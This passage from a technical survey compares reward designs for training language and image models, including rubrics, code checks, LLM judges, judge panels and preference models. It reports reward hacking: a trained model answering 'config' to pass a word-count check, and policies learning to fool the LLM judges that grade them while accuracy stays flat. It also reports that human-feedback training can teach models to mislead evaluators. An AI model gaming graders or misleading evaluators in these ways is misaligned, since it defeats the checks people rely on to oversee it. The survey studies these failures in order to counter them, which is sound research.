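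Changing the weighted sum recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single overall score recovered slightly more. Every trained policy still ended well below the untrained model, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of the loss. The problem also depends on the subject. Training on weighted sums lowered appropriateness less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised it in writing.

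A more direct remedy is to make unnecessary text cost something. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the rubric score as *recall*, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. They add *precision*, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. With equal weight on the two,

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has a recall of 0.6, and eight of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.4 and its reward is 0.48. Cutting ten unnecessary sentences would raise the precision to 0.8 and the reward to 0.69. The method decides which sentences are necessary by giving each criterion one unit of credit and dividing that credit among the sentences that address the criterion, so each sentence gets less when several repeat the same point.

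After training with the new reward, the model's answers beat the untrained model's in 68.0% of comparisons on medical prompts, up from 10.6% after training with the rubric score alone. On HealthBench, the share rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favour short, accurate answers. The new reward favours similar answers, so some of the gain may come from this overlap.

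### Passing the check without answering the question

Checks written in code can count words reliably, but they cover even less of what makes an answer good. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that models trained on such checks can prioritize the constraint over the request, and suggested adding a preference reward. Yoon and colleagues tested such training in five set-ups of Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models. It raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench but lowered answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10.

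One prompt asks the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The untrained model explained the function in a short paragraph and passed the check. The trained model's entire answer was "config", which also passed. Large commercial models can fail in the same way. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a good explanation, but when the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it wrote little more than the digits from 0 to 4.

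The ratings fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the model newly passed the check after training. Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is awkward, but the ratings also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already passed before training.

Bayes' rule shows what the reward leaves out. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the answer. The probability of an answer, given both the request and the constraints, is

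P(y | x, c) = P(c | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximizes

log P(c | x, y) + log P(y | x)

The check measures the first term, which is whether the answer meets the constraints. The reward ignores the second, which is how likely the answer would be as a response to the request alone. "Config" meets the constraints perfectly but would be a very unlikely response without them.

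A program can estimate the second term by giving the starting model only the request and averaging the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Simply adding this likelihood to the reward created a new exploit, because repetitive text is easy to predict. With Qwen3-1.7B, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

### CALIF's three regions

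Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a middle range of likelihood instead. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The program then measures how likely each answer is as a response to the request alone. The answer written with the constraints usually gives the lower limit of the range, and the other answer gives the upper limit.

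| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | Share of constraints met |
| Between the limits | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it meets at least one |
| Above the upper limit | 0 |

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.8, and three answers meet every constraint. An abrupt answer like "config", with a likelihood of −5, earns 1.0. A fuller answer at −1.0 earns 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.4 earns 0. If every answer in a group meets the constraints and none exceeds the upper limit, the 0.1 bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO scales it up to a full-sized update.

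| Average over five set-ups | Constraint satisfaction (out of 100) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint checks only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but lost about ten points of constraint satisfaction, more than half of the gain from training on the checks alone. Some of those points came from answers like "config", so not all of them were worth keeping. A stronger KL penalty was a worse tradeoff. With Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty large enough to preserve quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above the untrained model's 22.22, while CALIF reached 28.78.

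Both limits were necessary. Qwen3-1.7B's quality fell to 2.16 without the lower limit, the same as with the checks alone, and to 3.51 without the upper limit.

The improvement also carried over to three other tests that use rubrics. Models trained with CALIF beat the untrained models on 40 of 45 measures, compared with 14 for models trained on the checks alone. Language models graded these tests, as they did answer quality.

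CALIF needs no extra model, since training with a KL penalty already keeps a copy of the starting model. Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus when a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, rated an answer highly. For Tülu 3, this led to better answers than CALIF (5.43 compared with 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 compared with 29.78). CALIF's limits come from the starting model's answers, so the method assumes that this model already answers plain requests well. If it doesn't, staying close to its usual answers won't improve them.

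## Shared blind spots and collusion between grader and model

Many of the remedies above add more models, such as a stronger judge or a panel of judges. This helps only if the added models make different mistakes from the first. If the grader and the policy learned from similar data, the grader may accept a wrong answer for the same reason that the policy wrote it.

People sometimes call this collusion, but they use the word for several things that need different evidence.

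| Meaning of "collusion" | Evidence that would show it | Found in reward training? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Models fail on the same items more often than their accuracy predicts | Yes, though the cause is uncertain |
| Self-preference | A judge passes its own failures more often than other models' failures | Found in judges, but nobody has isolated its effect on training |
| Deliberate coordination | Verdicts depend on signals between the models or on an arrangement between them | Not in the experiments with fixed judges described below |

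In most reward training the judge's weights never change, so any coordination with the model would have to come from tendencies the judge already had. But *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when agents learn from reviewing each other's work, outcome-based rewards can favor accepting work without evidence, even if no agent intends to deceive.

### Errors that coincide

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore start from a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

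excess agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Agreement here is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91% of the time, the excess agreement is 0.5, or (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82). Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that errors overlap more between models with the same developer or base architecture.

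Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar tuning and similar architectures as causes, but doesn't establish which matters. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

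### A judge's preference for its own outputs

A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good. To rule this out, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that code can check and looked only at those an answer failed. They divided the judge's false-positive rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 20% in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5.

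On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had a self-preference ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above it given sampling error. The effect was much larger for computer programs, where GPT-5's ratio was about 20. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not remove it.

Self-preference with a ratio of 20 could come from GPT-5 making the same error as writer and judge, rather than from recognising and favouring its own style. For example, it may misread a programming problem, write the wrong program, and then misread the problem in the same way when judging that program. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have another model rewrite the program in a different style while keeping the mistake.

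The bias can also extend to similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

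A judge's preference for its own model family can be small or even negative. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often each of three judges chose feedback from its own family with how often the other judges chose it. Gemma and Llama chose their own family's feedback 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than the other judges did, while Qwen chose its own family's 2.8 points less often.

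*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison for a developer choosing a judge, covering 37 models and nine sets of problems. The researchers calculated how much accuracy would improve if a model kept generating answers until a judge accepted one. The gain was largest when the judge came from another family and smallest when the model judged itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or their own family. These results concern selection among finished answers, not training. Self-grading can also work, as Huang and colleagues' image generator showed.

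### Self-play that raised the pass rate but not accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3 models wrote four answers to each school mathematics question, then judged them without an answer key. DPO training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. A hidden program compared the final answers with the key but played no part in training.

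For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% over two rounds, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou also graded the answers with a frozen copy of the original model, to check that the answers had changed and not just the judge. The share of wrong answers that the frozen copy accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model and from 44% to 93% for the 8B model. The newly accepted errors were ordinary-looking solutions with bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than the earlier ones. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the judge's scores were not inflated and accuracy rose by about three points.

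Other judges then graded the 4B model's answers, without having taken part in its training.

| Judge | False-positive rate, before → after | Youden index, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.08 |

The errors therefore weren't specific to Qwen, but Llama accepted only nine percentage points more of them. About half of the fall in Llama's Youden index occurred because it accepted fewer correct answers.

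The effect was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B was both policy and judge. Llama was initially much stricter when judging its own work, with a false-positive rate of 0.13, so training had fewer accepted errors to reinforce. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy didn't improve in any of the five.

The setting also allowed large gaps between pass rate and accuracy. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which Zhou kept high by making the models answer without reasoning first. When the 4B model could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only about nine points. The experiment is most relevant to tasks that a policy usually fails.

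Zhou found that requiring the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's lowered the false-positive rate to 0.012, while telling it to recompute the problem left the rate at 0.72. Some of that improvement may have come from having more tokens to work with, since the ordinary judge had to return a score and explanation within 256 tokens.

A judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when used as the training reward. This method requires a task with a final answer to compare and a judge that can solve it. On programming problems, writing a solution first made a 1.7B judge worse. A judge that makes the same mistake as the policy will still accept the wrong answer.

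### The judge's ability or its distance from the policy

One explanation for judge hacking is that the policy becomes more capable than its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes the problem as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In its experiment, a policy about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash quickly learned to exploit its judge, the weaker Flash Lite. Adding a second model to criticise each answer maintained the judge's performance throughout training.

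*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) examined whether the gap or the judge's own ability matters more. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with judges that saw no answer key and replied with a single word. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, which began with 33% accuracy.

| Judge | AUROC at start | False-positive rate at start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
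|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size predicted this poorly across families. Because the judges started with different false-positive rates, Wang measured how much the policy raised each judge's rate as a share of the largest possible increase. For the 7–8B judges, this share was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

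Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's starting AUROC and −0.30 with the gap in ability. Only the first correlation was clearly different from zero.

Wang also chose two comparisons in advance to test whether the gap between policy and judge determined how fast hacking happened. In one, the gap was larger for the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge than for the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, so hacking should have taken at least as long with the 3B judge. But the false-positive rate got halfway to 100% after about 26 steps with the 3B judge, compared with 90 with the 7B judge. The other comparison also went against the gap explanation.

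This evidence favours the judge's ability as the explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, and the smaller one solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about a policy that is clearly better than its judge at solving the problems.

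An answer-key reward raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no clear gain for the 0.5B policy. The judges could therefore have caused the falls in the table's last column, but they cannot explain the lack of improvement under the best judge.

Wang found less overlap in errors between model families than Zhou did. Answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama-3.2-3B. Answers that fooled the two larger Qwen judges closed 7% to 36% of the gap between Llama-3.2-3B's pass rate and 100%. In Zhou's study, the shared errors closed 17% of that gap for Llama-3.1-8B and 65% for Gemma.

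Policies trained with the Llama judge also began ending their answers with "The answer is:", a common Llama phrase. Self-preference might explain this, but Wang didn't test whether the phrase itself earned more reward.

### Why three judges can count as fewer than two

A panel of judges can be much more accurate than its members if their mistakes are independent. For example, if three judges each pass 20% of wrong outputs, all three pass the same wrong output only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

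Now suppose that 10% of wrong outputs fall in a blind spot where every judge passes them. On the other 90%, the judges make independent mistakes and each passes 11.1%, so each judge still passes 20% of wrong outputs overall. The last row shows what happens if training shifts the policy's errors until 60% of them fall in the blind spot.

| Judges' errors | One judge passes | Majority passes | All three pass |
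|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Blind spot holds 10% of wrong outputs | 20% | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Blind spot holds 60% of wrong outputs | 64.4% | 61.4% | 60.1% |

Requiring all three passes makes the panel 25 times as strict as a single judge in the first row, but only about twice as strict in the second. By the last row, the panel is hardly better than one judge.

A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

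effective judges = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

where J is now the number of judges, not the Youden index. In the table's second row the correlation is 0.44, so three judges count as about 1.6. Adding more judges can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

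All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's performance and that expected of independent judges.

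The average correlation doesn't determine how often all the models fail on the same problem, so a developer has to measure this directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models it tested got 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics set wrong, but there were no such shared failures on 130 graduate-level science questions.

Zhou's self-play experiment included a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all did. After training, the panel passed 55% of wrong answers. It would have passed 47% if the judges had kept their new individual error rates but made their errors independently. Llama alone passed 57%, so the other two judges caught very few of the wrong answers it missed. Most of the failure came from each judge becoming easier to fool, and the correlation between their errors made it somewhat worse.

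Using the three-judge panel as the reward didn't help either. The share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more of them.

### What agreement between judges can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out why averaging scores has the same limit. Their August 2026 analysis divides each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. If the judges' own parts are independent and equally variable, then

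variance of the average error = shared variance + own variance / J

Suppose the judges' errors have a shared variance of 0.4, and each judge adds an independent variance of 0.6. One judge then has an error variance of 1.0, the average of three judges has 0.6, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.4. Disagreement between the judges reflects only the errors they don't share, so they can agree closely even when they are all wrong.

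The scores alone don't show how much error the judges share. If every judge gives an answer 0.8, its true quality may be 0.8, or it may be 0.5 with every judge scoring it 0.3 too high. Moya and colleagues' proof about a single grader similarly implies that some evidence has to come from outside the grader.

Searching over more candidate answers makes the grader's remaining error more harmful, because choosing the highest-scoring answer also favours answers whose scores are most overstated. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the expected overstatement has an upper limit that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from four to 16 candidates raises that limit by 41%.

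In one test, four real judges counted as about 1.5 independent ones. Panels still helped a little: when choosing the best of 32 answers to mathematics problems, a panel of five picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the more complicated ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. However, the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, and this test involved only selecting answers, without training. A small training experiment was inconclusive.

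### Dropping the answers that judges dispute

In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues used pairs of judges during GRPO training. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics for medical and science questions, with each judge giving an overall rating. When they trained with a single judge, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges they used.

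Averaging Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307, between the results from either judge alone. The researchers' method, RaRE, instead gives more weight to a judge that puts most of its probability on one rating. It also drops answers on which the judges differ too much, by replacing each one's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in the group, which makes the answer's advantage zero.

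| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, disputed answers dropped (RaRE) | 0.364 |

GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but RaRE still came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with an answer key, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

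RaRE's medical gain may be unreliable. The researchers chose the cut-off for disputes using part of HealthBench, and small changes to it had large and uneven effects. In that test, a cut-off that dropped about 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but one that dropped 2% lowered it to 0.273. If ordinary variation between training runs caused swings of that size, it could also explain RaRE's lead.

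Dropping disputed answers also discards cases where one judge is right. Suppose one judge gives a medical answer 5 out of 5 and the other gives it 2 because it recommends a dangerous dose. RaRE removes the answer from the update, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid the dose. If both judges miss the danger and give it 5, the answer stays in and training reinforces it. The method dropped about 5% of answers in medicine and 24% in science, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these could include safety problems that only one judge detected.

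### Checks that don't depend on another judge

Human audits can find shared errors only if they include answers that every judge accepted. Auditing only the disputed answers saves time but misses these errors. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, so checking 100 unanimous verdicts at random would have revealed about nine errors.

Reading the judges' explanations takes less work but catches fewer kinds of error. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested four VLMs as graders and found that they sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Reading the explanation can reveal that kind of scoring mistake, but not an error that the VLM never detected.

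People can have blind spots too. Zhou cites a study in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead human evaluators. Auditors therefore need an answer key, a source or a way to test the answer, and enough time to use it.

Executable checks avoid this problem where they are possible. A unit test runs the program, so how convincing the code looks doesn't affect the result. Such checks have gaps too, as the leaky Python tests showed.

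The remaining option is to keep some questions with known answers out of training and compare the judge's pass rate on them with the model's true accuracy. Zhou used only 128 questions for several of the audits, which is enough to estimate an accuracy of 20% to within about seven points. On those questions, the 4B model's pass rate ended 61 points above its accuracy. For open-ended requests, someone first has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

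## Choosing between verifier rewards and human preference

Correctness is easy to define for "six mugs on a white background" and hard for "a cosy kitchen". For requests like the second, a developer can train on human preferences instead. The grader can still be wrong, because a preference reward also comes from a trained model.

### Human ratings and the models that predict them

A direct human rating is a person's own judgment of an output, often a vote for the better of two, whereas a preference model only predicts such votes. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) describes a preference model that matched people's choices on 82.2% of an internal test. Some of its errors were probably on pairs of nearly equal quality, but a policy can learn to exploit the others.

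*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training on HPSv3, a newer version of the HPS preference model. The prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps, the policy added a person to the picture, and HPSv3 still gave it a high score.

Even a perfect prediction of votes wouldn't guarantee that a picture follows its prompt, because voters judge the whole picture. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial generators on 310 difficult prompts from real users, with about 30 yes-or-no checks per prompt, and compared the results with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks generators by people's votes. Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked above Recraft V4 on the leaderboard (15th versus 29th) but below it on the checks (tenth versus fourth of the 11).

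The two rankings of the 11 generators have a correlation of about 0.6, so the paper's conclusion that a high leaderboard rank doesn't predict prompt-following is too strong. The leaderboard also covers easier prompts. Still, someone who needs every detail right shouldn't choose a generator by its leaderboard rank.

Raters can give more useful answers when asked about prompt-following and appearance separately. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes a blind study in which people chose the image that better matched the prompt, then the better-rendered one regardless of the prompt. Each set of 100 prompts came with ten extra pairs in which one image belonged to an unrelated prompt, to catch careless raters. The raters could see that a generator trained on its own verdicts had become worse at following prompts.

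### What each reward covers

A policy can raise a preference score by improving beauty, style or correctness, whichever is easiest, while a verifier's score depends only on the listed requirements. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) compares versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each trained with Flow-GRPO on a different reward. PickScore is a preference model trained on about 500,000 human choices.

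| Training reward | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.61 | 22.34 |
| GenEval's detector | 0.95 | 0.65 | 22.51 |
| Text reader | 0.67 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
| PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |

Training on PickScore made the generator worse at getting objects, counts and positions right. Training on the two verifier rewards did not cause a similar drop in PickScore, although training on GenEval lowered a second preference measure from 0.279 to 0.272.

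### When to use a verifier

A verifier reward suits a requirement if people agree on what meets it, the grader is accurate on the policy's own outputs, and something else protects the qualities that the grader doesn't check. A developer can test all of this before starting a long training run.

Two people can test agreement by independently labeling the same 100 outputs. They should disagree only about odd cases for "exactly six mugs", but may disagree on a third of the outputs for "looks expensive", in which case even a perfect grader would have no clear standard to apply.

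Running the audit described earlier on the current policy's outputs tests the verifier's accuracy. Three false positives that all involve overlapping mugs are more concerning than three unrelated ones, because the policy can learn to produce overlapping mugs.

To check qualities the criteria don't list, the developer can train briefly on the verifier alone, then ask people who haven't seen the criteria whether they would rather use outputs from before or after training. If they prefer the earlier outputs, as judges without the rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the run needs a KL penalty, a preference reward or extra checks.

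### When preference is the better guide

People can often tell which of two outputs is better without being able to list the reasons. A condolence letter can name the person who died, express sympathy and offer help, yet still sound cold. Adding "sounds warm" to the rubric doesn't define warmth, so the judge's scores may not match the reader's impression. A checklist reward also stops increasing once an output passes every item, whereas a preference model can still rank two outputs that both pass.

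Prompting a general-purpose VLM is a poor substitute for training a preference model on human votes. Kao and colleagues found that prompted VLMs were up to 10% worse than trained preference models at predicting people's choices in two collections of image votes.

The drawback is the number of votes required. Ban and colleagues, in their work on frontier generators, trained preference models on different numbers of votes and used each one as part of the reward when training FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the trained generator's pictures with the original's.

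| Votes used to train the preference model | Win rate of the trained generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase added seven points, while the last elevenfold increase added about three. Each result comes from one training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Kao and colleagues need far fewer votes because they use them to choose criteria for a VLM instead of training a new model. They start with 256 pairs of pictures and the choice people made for each. A VLM explains each choice and turns its explanations into general rules, such as one about natural lighting. It then scores every picture on every rule from 0 to 1, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the choices:

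P(people prefer A) = σ( Σ w(j) × [score(j, A) − score(j, B)] )

Here σ converts a number into a probability, and *w(j)* is the weight of rule *j*. Suppose picture A scores 0.4 higher on an object-placement rule with weight 2, and 0.3 lower on a lighting rule with weight 1. The weighted sum is 0.5, so the predicted chance that people prefer A is 62%. The regression gives redundant rules a weight of zero, and new rules come from pairs that the current list predicts incorrectly.

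The result is a readable list whose weights come from people's choices. But because the list is general, it may miss a detail that matters for only one prompt.

### Checklists compared with reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) made one of the most direct comparisons for written answers. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had Qwen2.5-72B write a checklist for each. To find requirements that were easy to miss, they first showed the model answers of varying quality and asked how an answer could fail. The model also rated each item's importance from 0 to 100.

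The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers per instruction. The 72B judge scored each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. If code could check an item, they averaged the code's result with the judge's score. They kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and trained the policy with DPO to favour the answer with the higher weighted score.

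The paper compared this with other ways of choosing the better answer, including two reward models (Skywork and ArmoRM) and the same 72B judge without a checklist. The first three tests in the table measure how well answers meet stated constraints. The last two give win rates against GPT-4 on general requests, adjusted for style or length.

| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
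|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

The paper's title is broader than its results. Checklists did best on all three constraint tests, but Skywork did best on both general ones. These results fit the idea that a model learns to meet requirements from checklists and to write answers people like overall from preference rewards.

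The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because it holds the judge's ability constant. Adding the checklist raised the FollowBench score from 70.3 to 75.3. The wording of the checklist also mattered. When the 72B model wrote the items from the instruction without seeing any answers, the FollowBench score was only 72.8 and IFEval fell to 69.5.

In a standard test of reward models, Skywork picked the preferred answer more often than the checklists did, scoring 89.9% against 80.7% on difficult chat questions and 93.0% against 71.4% on safety questions. So accuracy at predicting preferences didn't determine which reward taught constraints best. Viswanathan and colleagues warn against using checklists in place of safety training.

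No people judged the trained models' answers. DPO also used a fixed set of answers, so the policy had less opportunity to find the judge's mistakes than it would have had with GRPO. Still, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers required in every checklist that the answer address the request directly. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 chips. With five scores per item it took 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were then less consistent.

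### Comparisons for images, including human votes

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on either HPSv3 or a checklist reward. Training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% but improved neither HPSv3 nor PickScore.

They then trained Flux.1-dev on a checklist and PickScore together. The checklist score rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone had raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. The larger checklist gain from adding PickScore is surprising, and one run per reward isn't enough to establish the effect.

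The later work on FLUX.2-dev used other models to compare pictures from before and after training. The table gives the win rates against the original generator, measured with Ban and colleagues' own preference model, which was trained on Arena votes.

| Training reward | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
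| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with a check for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |

The combined rewards did better under both judges, but the last check made almost no difference under GPT-5.4. The win rates are probably a little high because the researchers used the same 1,000 prompts to pick the best of five saved versions of each model.

People then compared pictures from some of the trained models and other generators in blind tests on the Arena leaderboard. Training with the rewards in the table's last row raised FLUX.2-dev's score from 1,133 to 1,190. Averaging that model's weights with those of a second model, trained with the veto on garbled text and unwanted realism, raised the score to 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points means beating the original model about 60% of the time. Similar training raised Ideogram-4 from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds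 to a win rate of about 53% against the original.

These votes are good evidence that combined rewards can produce pictures people prefer, but they don't show that combining beats either reward alone, because the vote didn't include the single-reward models. The preference model was also trained on votes from the same leaderboard, which the researchers' company runs. The test therefore favoured a policy trained to please those voters, and the gain might be smaller with a different audience.

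### Ways to combine the rewards

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum, but the reward with the larger spread can dominate it. In the table below, four pictures generated from the same prompt each have a checklist score between 0 and 1 and a preference score between 1 and 4. The last three columns each combine these scores by a different rule.

| Picture | Checks passed | Preference score | Plain sum | Sum after normalising each reward | Preference counts only if every check passes |
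|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | −0.13 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 | +1.17 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | +0.61 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.66 | 0 |

The plain sum favours C, the most attractive picture, although it fails 40% of the checks. Normalising each reward before adding, as GRPO does with a single reward, gives the two rewards equal influence and favours B. The strict rule favours A, the only picture that passes every check.

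In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues normalise scores within each group. Liu and colleagues describe a similar method, Multi-GRPO, in their survey. Normalising within a group can magnify trivial differences when the group's scores are nearly equal. In the FLUX.2-dev work, Ban and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts instead.

The strict rule makes sense when an attractive picture that doesn't follow the prompt has no value. But like any all-must-pass rule, it can't separate better pictures from worse ones when they all fail. And if the grader wrongly fails a correct picture, that picture loses its preference reward too. The veto described earlier is milder because a flagged picture keeps its checklist reward.

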